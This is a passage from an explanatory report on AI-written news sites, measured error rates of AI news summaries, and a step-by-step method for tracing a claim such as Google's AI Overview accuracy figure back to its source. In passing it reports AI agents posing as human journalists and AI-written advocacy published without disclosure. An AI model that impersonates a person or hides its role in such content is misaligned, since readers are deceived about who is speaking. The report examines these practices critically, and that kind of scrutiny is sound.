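- Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client.
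- Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps to finance.

The first two points make it reasonable to suspect that Novus runs Acutus. The last two are much weaker, because a firm's client doesn't necessarily pay for everything the firm does, and Johnston produced no payment, contract or ownership record. His headline still said that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links circumstantial and had received no answer from OpenAI before publication. The Tom's Hardware headline, *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, stated the connection without "appears".

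Plagiarism Today later described Acutus as most directly tied to Novus, and reported that both OpenAI and Leading the Future had distanced themselves from the site. Acutus had published nothing new since April. The same article also calls it a site "backed by massive companies, Super PACs and PR firms", a claim that goes beyond the available evidence. The safest conclusion is that Acutus published undisclosed AI-written advocacy, that Novus was probably involved, and that no direct evidence connects the site to OpenAI.

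Democrats have benefited from similar sites. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes sites of unknown origin that target close congressional races. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Several groups that NPR contacted either denied involvement or didn't reply. The Beacon may not belong in a count of automated news, because 16 stories are few enough to write without AI.

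But the case matters for judging sites with few readers. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races, ChatGPT cited the network in about half of its answers. Acutus also had almost no human audience, and its operators had set it up to encourage crawling by AI companies.

### Local news ventures

Nota, a company that sells AI tools to newsrooms, launched 11 bilingual sites in September 2025 for American counties that it said lacked local coverage. Editors were supposed to work from public material such as press releases and videos of council meetings. Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, found more than 70 stories that used the work of 53 journalists at 29 outlets without credit. Some of those outlets belonged to Nota's customers. A reporter at Axios had already asked the company about "stolen" content.

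One of the two editors, Jorge Rodríguez, confirmed that he had taken local news articles, run them through Nota's tools and published the results under his own name. He apologised, but said he had worked without clear guidelines and under a quota he could not have met by ordinary reporting. Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, closed the sites permanently. He blamed contractors for not following the company's standards and said the sites were experiments that the public was never meant to see, but Nota's press release had listed all 11 addresses. Brandau had also told Axios, in *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026), that editorial staff fact-checked and wrote every story.

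According to the AI-written summary in *AI-Powered Local News Network Shuts Down After Plagiarism Scandal*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, the AI system plagiarised the journalists. But Poynter's reporting shows that a person found the journalists' articles and fed them to the software.

Nota had a chief executive to question, but the publisher of a site called The Austin was harder to reach. A writer for The Austin Chronicle traced the site's contact address to Nexcom Media, which has dozens of news sites, mostly in Texas. The office address was a shared co-working space, and neither the co-working company nor the building's managers replied to the writer's emails.

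### Motives and accuracy

A site funded by advertising can earn as much from a false story as from a true one. An AI content farm called "News 24" reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, the American football final, over the choice of half-time performer, but Coca-Cola wasn't a sponsor. According to NewsGuard, the story carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large brands, because automated systems place advertisements regardless of a site's quality. This doesn't mean that most such articles are false. Paraphrasing real reporting is the cheapest way to fill a page, and a plain paraphrase of a good article is often accurate.

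Publishing more articles, and novel ones, brings in more search traffic. Brown Brothers Media's titles often ran many slight variations on one story under long, emotional headlines, and each variation was another chance to depart from the source. Google penalised National Today for "scaled content abuse", which concerns mass production. That penalty gives an operator a reason to publish less or conceal the practice better, but no particular reason to correct mistakes.

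When the motive is influence, an article can mislead even if every sentence is accurate. In January, Acutus published an article attacking the companies that manage prescription drug benefits for American insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law to rein them in. The drug makers' trade group, PhRMA, had lobbied for that law and is a Novus client. The site's internal log listed "PhRMA statements" among the sources, but the article quoted nobody from PhRMA. Checking each fact in the article might have found no errors. State-backed operations can be cruder. NewsGuard has linked 358 of its 3,006 sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian campaign that publishes false stories on sites built to look like local newspapers.

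When an established outlet cuts its staff, fewer people are left to check facts by phone, but readers still trust the reputation that earlier reporters built. Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human, and found at least one fabricated or wrong claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. AI use may not explain the whole difference, since flagged articles come disproportionately from small papers, which tend to have fewer editors.

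Filling gaps in local coverage is the most defensible motive, and it led to some honest work on Nota's sites. Dulce Ramos, who worked there until December, told Poynter that she relied only on official websites and public images, and listened to recordings of the meetings she covered. She produced 10 to 15 stories a week, though Rodríguez said the target was 10 to 15 a day. A county without a newspaper also has nobody to notice errors in the automated version, so checking matters most there. Brandau said a Nota story cost under $10. Tom Lappas, who publishes the *Henrico Citizen* in Virginia and whose stories Nota copied, said that at that price nobody would have time to watch a three-hour recording of a meeting to check the AI's work.

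## How often, and in what ways, do automated summaries get the news wrong?

Current AI systems usually summarise a news article correctly when they have the whole text. In the largest test so far, published in July 2026, about one sentence in forty contradicted the article, and about one in seven contained something the article didn't support. Systems do worse when they have to find the news themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how often the articles on automated news sites contain errors.

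### Kinds of error

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists examine more than 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the errors they found into 38 types, some of which overlap. The journalists were judging chatbot answers, but most of these errors can also occur in an article.

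Invented quotations are among the easier errors to prove, because a reader can search the source for the words. The BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Two quotations in the answer, one attributed to the union and one to the city council, appeared in none of the cited sources. Perplexity also reworded a third quotation while keeping its meaning, changing the union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

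When a summary drops an "alleged", a "may" or a "more than", the error is harder to notice because everything left in the sentence comes from the source. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues found this problem while preparing their test, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). They had an AI model write quiz questions from BBC articles, and it turned "more than 34%" into 34% and "less than C$5m" into C$5m. According to *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), language models also change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it, and making their output less random doesn't fix this.

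A summary can mislead by giving a correct number but misstating what it refers to. ChatGPT told the BBC that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", when seven was the figure for the UK alone. Some systems also round numbers, and Suzgun and colleagues saw 35.76 kilometres become 40.

Automated summaries sometimes attribute real quotes to the wrong person. For example, ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". His economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it, and the page ChatGPT cited named her correctly.

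Systems also merge separate events. Microsoft's Copilot implied that Elon Musk had resigned as an adviser to President Trump because of the argument over whether Musk had given a Nazi salute. Neither the source it cited nor the public record supports this.

Old news can pass for current news if nobody checks the date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope in answers to broadcasters, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

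Automated summaries can present satire and opinion as fact because they tend to leave out the signs that identify them. When Radio France asked Gemini about Musk's gesture, Gemini used a comic radio segment as evidence and gave Radio France as the source. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, which was an opinion the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra gave in an interview.

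In the remaining kind of error, the summary accurately repeats a false source. In May 2026 the *Telegraph*, the *Sun*, the *Mirror* and several other papers reported that Thai policemen disguised as female dancers had caught a drug dealer. Someone had used AI to add the costumes to a photograph on a police station's Facebook page, according to *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of AI failures (Tobitt, 2026). Comparing the papers with one another wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because they all relied on the same picture.

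### Free assistants in 2025

The research behind the toolkit, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), is still the best-known measurement of how AI handles news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and ranged from "Where is Elon Musk from?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, added comment and the separation of opinion from fact.

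The main results cover 2,709 answers. The journalists found at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a user, in 45% of them, and at least one problem of any kind, including minor ones, in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
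|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's figure of about three-quarters includes answers with poor sourcing as well as answers with factual errors. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page, and 54% contained a claim about sources that was wrong or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about fires in Los Angeles, Gemini presented its points as "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC. The facts in such an answer may be correct, but the reader can't tell from the answer itself.

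Some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, as did 47% of those about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. News contains many numbers that change from day to day, and these are difficult for any summariser.

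There are good reasons not to treat the 45% as a general error rate for AI news. The broadcasters compete with the assistants for audiences, the EBU used the findings to press for regulation, and the journalists were often judging how an assistant had treated their own employer. Their judgements may still be right, and the published examples are mostly easy to confirm, but a neutral panel might have called fewer problems significant. Asking the assistants to use the broadcaster's material may also have caused some of the false sourcing. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster without using its pages. The assistants also had to find material and answer a question, whereas a site that rewrites an article already has at least some of the text.

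The answers are now eighteen months old, and the assistants were already improving then. For BBC questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The real improvement was probably greater, because the first round used paid versions of some assistants. The EBU (2025) said it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared.

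### Newer systems

The July 2026 test is closer to what an automated news site does. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and had the AI features of three browsers summarise each one, producing 41,331 summaries. An AI model then checked every sentence of each summary against the article, and the researchers validated its judgements against human ones.

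The article supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary. It contradicted 2.5%, and the remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor refuted. Microsoft's Edge did best, with 88.3% supported, and Google's Chrome did worst, with 76.6%. The outlet's politics made almost no difference. When the researchers read 90 summaries closely, they found few outright inventions. Most of the faults were loose wording or background that the system had added. Some of that background may well have been true, but it wasn't in the article.

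Those 90 summaries averaged just under ten sentences. If that is typical, a rate of 2.5% means about one contradicted sentence for every four summaries. The EBU found a significant accuracy problem in one in five answers. The two tests used different systems and standards, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but an error rate per sentence looks far lower than a rate per answer even when performance is similar.

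Xia and colleagues also measured tone, and found that the browsers softened the tone of 56% of the articles that expressed anger. They toned down 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans but 23% of those hostile to Republicans, a gap that the researchers think may come from the way the articles expressed their views. A calmer summary isn't necessarily less accurate, but someone who reads only the summary of an angry, partisan article won't learn about its tone, which would help them decide how far to trust the article.

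Browsers have an advantage here, because the reader has already opened the right page. Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots without that advantage. For two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about BBC stories published the same day. The chatbots got 88% right overall, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6%. On one day in April, the researchers repeated the exercise with and without the multiple-choice options. Accuracy was 87% with the options and about 70% without them. The lower figure is probably closer to what a user would experience.

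More than 70% of the mistakes happened because the chatbot had found the wrong page or no useful page. BBC Hindi, for example, had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but chatbots answered 10–12%, the figure in English-language sources. Such an answer matches a real page, but not the one the question was about. On an automated site, the same kind of error would produce a fluent, properly sourced article with last year's figure in it. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, against 89–91% in the other languages.

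Dropped or misapplied qualifiers accounted for only 1.5% of the errors, and confusion over time for 1.8%. Both shares are probably higher in summaries. The researchers say that many mix-ups over dates fell into other categories, and a multiple-choice question supplies the careful wording that a summariser would have to preserve itself.

The researchers also added false details to some of the English questions. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. The worst, GPT-5, accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Each chatbot was tested on only 100 such questions, which were designed to deceive. Still, a news system that starts from a garbled post on X faces much the same problem as a chatbot given a misleading question.

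*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from news stories to European legislation. Readers who didn't know which summaries were human ranked them above a model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries as more faithful and more informative, but found GPT's and Claude's more coherent. Readers who judge a summary by how smoothly it reads may therefore choose one that is, on average, less reliable.

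AI companies have since released stronger models, which probably make fewer of these errors. No comparable test of the models from autumn 2026 seems to exist yet.

### Errors that reached readers

In February 2026 a website called Surrey Speak, which covers the Vancouver area, reported that the politician William Azaroff had resigned as executive director of his party over old tweets. *Inside a Surrey 'Local News' Site Run by AI* (Vescera, 2026) established that Azaroff had never held that job and had not resigned from anything. He had just become the party's candidate for mayor, and he said he had never written anything like the tweets. The article also invented a regretful statement from him and a promise of change from the party. Its supposed author, "John N.", had published six other stories that day.

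Azaroff's team wondered whether the story was a political attack, but he thought an opponent wouldn't have got it "so obviously wrong". Dimitris Dimitriadis of NewsGuard thought the software had probably produced the story because Azaroff's name was trending after his nomination. If so, the story was never a faithful summary of any source.

In another, more typical error, Surrey Speak reported that unionised Amazon workers had won a large pay rise through collective bargaining. The workers did get a rise, but only because their union had complained to a tribunal that Amazon had unfairly left them out. A reader who checked only whether the workers had received more money would have missed the error.

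The site deleted the Azaroff article after ten days without a retraction, so anyone who had already read or copied it would not have known it was wrong. Vescera linked a software company to Surrey Speak through shared phone numbers and addresses, but the company denied running the site.

Established newsrooms with rules and editors make mistakes too. The Daily Beast, an American news site, says in its *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence* that it sees AI's initial potential in summarisation. The site experimented with having AI write its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. According to Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails.

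McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, uses a tool that rewrites its own reporters' stories for different audiences. Errors should be easiest to avoid here, because the tool has the full text and the reporters can check the result. *Erroneous AI* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that when the *Sacramento Bee* used the tool on a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a member of Congress, one sentence merged the accounts of different women. This was a serious error, because who said what is central to a story about assault allegations. The reporters had reviewed the new version and missed it. The paper removed the line but published no correction, and a McClatchy executive said only that an editor had found the attribution unclear.

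In several of the cases in Press Gazette's list, a journalist mistook an AI summary for a quotation. In April 2026 *The New York Times* quoted the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats". He hadn't used the word. An AI tool had summarised his views and put the summary in quotation marks, and the reporter had not checked it. The correction came more than two weeks later. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland, made the same mistake repeatedly on his blog about journalism by writing from AI summaries of reports. A reporter from NRC, a Dutch newspaper that Vandermeersch once edited, could not verify quotations in 15 of the 53 posts.

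A list of failures can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many summaries were published without a mistake over the same period. The list is also a poor sample, because a strange quotation is more likely to be noticed in *The New York Times*, which has millions of readers, than on a content farm that may have none. Vandermeersch's 15 in 53 is an error rate, but it reflects only one man's habits.

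In January 2023, after someone pointed out errors in a story drafted by its AI tool, the American technology site CNET reviewed all 77 of its AI-assisted stories and corrected 41. Only a small number needed substantial changes, and some of the rest had faults such as incomplete company names. The software was also primitive by today's standards.

Settling the matter would require checking every claim in a random sample of articles from automated news sites against the articles or documents behind them. No one seems to have done this. In the closest comparison, Russell and colleagues found invented or wrong claims in 41 of 100 newspaper articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and in 5 of 100 that it had labelled human, but those articles weren't necessarily rewrites of anything. Published corrections are no substitute. For example, Redazione Zero's four corrections might mean that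 it makes very few errors or that few readers have reported them.

### Rewriting a rewrite

The tests above all measure a single step, from a source to a summary, but many derivative articles are more than one step from their source. Suppose that each claim in an article has a 98% chance of surviving one rewrite intact. The probability that all ten claims in a ten-claim article survive is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If a second site rewrites the first site's version, and a third rewrites the second's, each claim has had three chances to go wrong, and the probability that all ten are still right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

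| Rewrites in a row | Chance that one particular claim is intact | Chance that all ten are intact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 82% |
| 2 | 96% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 55% |
| 5 | 90% | 36% |

The 98% is only an illustration, though it is close to the 97.5% of browser sentences that didn't contradict their article. The middle column applies when a single fact matters, and it is fairly reassuring. The right-hand column applies to a reader relying on the whole article.

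The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every claim is equally likely to go wrong, and that nobody in the chain looks at the original. Real errors tend to cluster. A system that fetches the wrong page may get all ten claims wrong, then write the next forty-nine articles perfectly. If errors were clustered as tightly as possible, 94% of articles would still be intact after three rewrites. If no article ever had more than one error, only 41% would be. The 55% lies between these extremes, and nobody has the data to determine where real chains fall. Some claims are also more likely to go wrong than others. A company's name will usually survive, but "according to a person familiar with the talks" often won't.

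The third assumption is the easiest to break, and breaking it helps the most. If the third site works from the original, it starts again from 82%, whatever the second site did. Three sites that each rewrite the original separately don't compound one another's errors, and a reader can compare them to see where they differ.

The table understates the problem because the calculation counts only damage to existing claims, and summaries also commonly add claims that their sources don't support. If the first site adds a plausible but unsupported sentence and the second site copies it faithfully, a check of the second article against the first will pass, and the two sites will appear to agree.

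In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), language models repeatedly translated English news articles into other languages and back, and researchers compared each English version with the first. Distortions built up as the number of translations grew. However, one of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and well behind current systems, and few news stories are translated that many times. *From 'May' to 'Is'* had more mixed results. When models repeatedly rewrote the same text, the degree of certainty it expressed sometimes settled down and sometimes kept drifting in one direction.

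### People get things wrong too

Long before chatbots, Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005) reported that people who appeared in local stories in 14 American newspapers found errors in 61% of the stories. This figure is not comparable with the 5 in 100 that Russell and colleagues found among articles labelled human-written in 2025, because the two studies counted different things. Maier's figure includes complaints about emphasis and missing context from people with a stake in the story, which makes it more like the EBU's 81% for problems of any size. Neither the 61% nor the 81% can be fairly compared with a count of invented facts.

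Human writers also drop qualifiers such as "may". In a 2014 *BMJ* paper, Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University studied 462 press releases about health research from British universities. They found that 40% gave more direct advice than the research papers they described. When a release exaggerated in this way, 58% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. Most of the exaggerated advice in the news stories was therefore already in the press releases.

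## How can a reader trace a claim back to the original reporting?

The surest way to check a claim is to trace it to the original reporting, because each rewrite can distort it. A reader can do this in seven steps: isolate the claim, read its attribution, find the earliest article, open the primary source, compare the versions, look for replies and corrections, and record the findings.

The claim that Google's AI Overviews are about 91% accurate is a good one to practise on, because the sources behind it are open to read. Many technology sites repeated it in April 2026. The figure is genuine, but it comes from a test of obscure factual questions that included no current news, and most retellings leave that out.

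### Isolate the claim

A sentence in a news article often contains several claims with different origins. For example, Popular Science's *Study* credits AI Overviews with "correct and reputably sourced summaries 9 out of 10 times". The 91% figure relates only to whether the answers are correct, not to whether their sources are reputable. The same article later criticises the Overviews for relying on Facebook and Reddit.

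The claim to trace is only that AI Overviews are about 91% accurate. It leaves out who measured the accuracy, when, on what kind of question, and across how many answers. Writing down these gaps before searching helps, because a fluent article can make a reader forget to ask about them.

### Read the attribution

The retellings trace the figure to the *New York Times* and Oumi but describe their roles differently. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* credits "a New York Times analysis with AI startup Oumi". According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi did the work on the newspaper's behalf. If Oumi ran the test, its own account is the place to look for the method, and the *Times* article is a news report about Oumi's experiment.

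Popular Science, Search Engine Land and The Decoder all rely on that one analysis, so together they count as a single source.

The byline on a summary may name the person who wrote the source article. Feedbagel, a site that condenses other sites' articles, has a page called *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale* under the name of Frank Landymore, who writes for Futurism. The page summarises an article by Landymore, and he probably didn't write the summary. Anyone who wants to quote him should open the original article, *Analysis Finds That Google’s AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation*.

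### Find the earliest article

The best search terms are details that rewriters tend to keep, such as an odd number, an uncommon name or a short quotation. "91%" appears on too many pages to be helpful. "4,326", which the *Times* gives as the number of Google searches in each round of the test, is much better. So is "serious holes", a phrase that the Google spokesman Ned Adriance used about the study. Headlines are poor search terms because each site writes its own.

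These terms bring up the retellings, including one from Search Engine Land that ends with the title of the *Times* article, "How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?", and a warning that it requires a subscription. A search for the title finds two open copies, the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* and, in Malaysia, The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). Both end with a line naming the *Times* as the original publisher, so they are syndicated copies, not rewrites. When no open copy exists, the reader has to rely on less direct evidence.

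The Star's copy is dated 8 April 2026. The technology site TechRepublic's retelling, *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026), is dated 21 April. Dates can't prove which article came first, since sites sometimes change them, but here they fit the attributions.

Syndicated copies may be incomplete. Search Engine Land describes an example from the *Times* in which Google gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. The Decoder describes another, in which Google named the wrong river near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Neither example is in the syndicated copies in the Miami Herald or The Star. The *Times* probably left some material out of the version it licensed, so Drago's absence from the Miami Herald copy doesn't mean that Search Engine Land invented the example.

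### Open the primary source

About a week after the *Times* article, Oumi published its own account of the study, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), which gives most of the details missing from the article.

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI built to measure how well language models recall facts. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe it as 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. One question is who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each question and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong.

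For every question, Oumi's software ran a Google search. If the results page had an AI Overview, the software took a screenshot, turned it into text and collected the passages that the Overview linked to. If there was no Overview, the software tried again several times. Oumi then used one AI model, GPT-5, to judge whether the Overview contained SimpleQA's answer, and another, its own HallOumi++, to judge whether the linked passages supported each claim in the Overview. People checked a small sample of these judgements.

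Oumi kept only the answers whose links all led to a specific passage that the software could find. This left 1,609 answers in the February 2026 round, of which 1,472 (91%) contained the right answer.

Webb gives the hand check's result for only 25 accurate Overviews, on which HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negatives. A sample that small can miss quite common mistakes. A judge that was wrong on one Overview in ten would make no mistakes in a sample of 25 about 7% of the time.

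Webb gives no hand-check result for the other judge, which produced the 91%. He also calls it GPT-4 instead of GPT-5 in one place, probably by mistake. The missing result matters less because comparing a short answer with a reference answer is easy. Wei and colleagues read 300 gradings by an older OpenAI model doing the same job and disagreed with two.

Webb's post gives only totals, so outsiders can't use it to regrade the individual answers. He also writes for Oumi, the company that ran the study, and the post promotes its tools, which is a reason to read him carefully. But he knows how Oumi did the work, while the *Times* had to learn it from Oumi.

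### Compare the wording, the numbers and the dates

Webb explains that an Overview counted as accurate if it answered the question correctly. The test ignored errors in anything else the Overview mentioned. The answer about Drago would count as accurate if the question was about his age, even though it gave the wrong date of death. The Overviews in the test contained about three claims each, so an "accurate" one could still contain a mistake.

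The *Times* reports that each round "focused on 4,326 Google searches" and gives the accuracy in the next sentence, so a reader would assume that the 91% refers to 4,326 answers. In Webb's account it refers to 1,609, a little over a third of that. Chance alone would move a result based on 1,609 answers by only a point or two. The larger risk is that the questions left out were harder or easier than the rest, and nobody outside Oumi can tell whether they were.

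The *Times* and Webb both state that Gemini 3 was behind the Overviews by February 2026, and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in January* confirms that it had just become the default. It is less clear which model was behind them in the October 2025 round. The *Times* and Webb call it Gemini 2, but Google's *AI in Search* announced in May 2025 that a custom version of Gemini 2.5 was coming to AI Overviews in the United States. "Gemini 2" may be shorthand for the whole family. A retelling that named Gemini 2.5 would misreport the *Times* but might still be right about the model.

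The *Times* wrote that the answers it calls "ungrounded" linked to websites that did not "completely support" the information. Landymore, in the Futurism article, dropped "completely" and wrote that the websites "didn't support the information". Chandler also left the word out, writing that the Overviews "cited sources which didn't actually support what they were asserting". But under the *Times*'s wording, an Overview that makes three claims counts as ungrounded even if the linked pages support two of them.

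The worst change is on Feedbagel, whose page describes the article as "trustworthy" and "fact-dense" but says the 9% error rate "translates to roughly five trillion incorrect answers served to users". Five trillion is the number of searches Google handles in a year, as Futurism's article correctly says, so Feedbagel's version would make every one of them wrong. The error probably arose because the text was cut off, since a quotation from Landymore on Feedbagel's page ends at "five trillion. That's roughly", just before the words that explain the number. The summariser may well have had only the opening of his article.

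### Check the *Times* as well

The *Times* is the earliest report, but it describes someone else's study. It states that 37% of correct answers were ungrounded in October and 56% in February. The same percentages appear in a chart in Webb's post, but there they are shares of all answers, correct and incorrect, to the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable answers from both rounds.

| Answers | Round | Correct | Correct, but with an unsupported claim | The same, as a share of correct answers |
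|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | October 2025 | 89% | 37% | about 42% |
| 158 | February 2026 | 94% | 56% | about 60% |
| 1,609 | February 2026 | 91% | 52% | about 57% |

The *Times* describes the measure in the last column, but its numbers don't match the rows for the 158 questions. The simplest explanation is that somebody at the newspaper or at Oumi mistook a share of all answers for a share of the correct ones. But the *Times* clearly had some figures that Webb didn't publish, because its 85% accuracy for October isn't in his post. It may have had fuller tables in which 37% and 56% are right. The larger February set gives 57%, close to the newspaper's 56%.

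Even if this is a mistake, it changes little. By any of these counts, more than half of the correct answers in February had an unsupported claim, and the share rose between the rounds. The comparison rests on few answers, though, since the improvement in accuracy from 89% to 94% on the 158 questions is about eight answers.

Landymore wrote that Gemini 2's answers were ungrounded "37 percent of the time", leaving out the *Times*'s restriction to correct answers. This is an unfaithful summary of the *Times*, but it is closer to Webb's chart than the newspaper's version is, because the chart uses all the answers as its base.

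Webb's own headline doesn't match his figures either. He calls an Overview trustworthy if it is correct and its sources fully support it. Only 630 of the 1,609 (39%) met that standard, so 61% were untrustworthy by his definition, not the headline's 50%. The headline probably rounds the 52% that were correct but had an unsupported claim. Readers who reach the primary source still need to compare its headline with its figures.

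### Recalculate the errors per hour

The most quoted part of the *Times* article is its estimate that Google gives "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The newspaper attributes this to Oumi, but Webb's post has no such calculation, only a joke that people search Google "googols" of times a year. A reader can't trace the estimate back further than the *Times*, but can repeat the calculation.

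Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. At a 9% error rate, that would mean 51 million wrong answers an hour, but only if every search produced an AI Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found Overviews on about 18% of the searches that a panel of Americans made in March 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found them on 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026. Both figures are below the 50% that Chandler assumed.

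| Share of searches with an Overview | Basis | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Every search has one | 51 million |
| 50% | Chandler's assumption | 26 million |
| 18% | Americans' searches, March 2025 | 9 million |
| 13.7% | Trending searches, spring 2026 | 7 million |

Overviews would have to appear on about two in five searches to reach even 20 million an hour. Neither measurement comes near that, but both may understate today's rate. The first is old, and half of the trending searches were about sport. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions.

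The calculation also depends on ordinary searches going wrong as often as SimpleQA's questions do, which nobody has established. If only 3% of everyday Overviews were wrong, every figure in the table would fall by two-thirds. Several million errors an hour is a reasonable guess, but "tens of millions" requires an assumption that isn't in the article.

Chandler deserves some credit for stating the 50% assumption behind his figure of 616.4 million wrong answers a day. The figure is far too precise for such a round input, but a reader who doubts the 50% can replace it. Search Engine Land gives "millions of inaccurate answers every day" under its headline and "tens of millions of answers every hour" in its text. The second rate is at least a hundred times the first if "millions" means a few million, and a reader who stops at the headline sees only the smaller one.

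### Look for replies and corrections

The *Times* article includes Google's reply, in which Adriance objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

Google researchers had explained the basis for the first objection months earlier. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and offered the result as a better test.

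Wrong reference answers can explain only part of the 9%. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of questions are faulty. If Google had answered all of those correctly and been marked wrong each time, its true accuracy would be about 94%. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, or 12%, because of conflicting sources. But they had already been favouring questions that leading models got wrong, which are more likely to have faulty answers, so the share for the whole of SimpleQA is probably well below 12%.

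Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two tests are within about three points of each other. But the scores are similar partly because of how Haas and colleagues built the new test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 55.1 to 58.4 as they cleaned up the questions, then fell to 55.6 when they removed the easiest ones to keep the test hard. The scores also measure models answering from memory, while AI Overviews can search.

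Webb's reply doesn't address Google's second objection, which is the better one. People don't often ask Google who won an engineering award in 2010. But the test may still be fair to Google, because a search engine can usually find a page with the answer, even if the question is hard for a model working from memory. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. Everyday searches about health or politics may have no single right answer.

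SimpleQA doesn't cover current news, because Wei and colleagues required every question to be answerable by the end of 2023, with an answer that wouldn't change. The *Times* article opens with a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview said there were "no credible reports" of his death, directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about it. SimpleQA could not have included that question, so the 91% can't be used as an accuracy rate for AI summaries of the news.

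An independent test would be the best reply, and Xu and colleagues come closest to one. They used an AI model to check 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews, and it found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. The pages contradicted the claim or one another in 4.1% of cases and didn't address the claim in the other 7.0%. Oumi, however, found about a third of claims unsupported.

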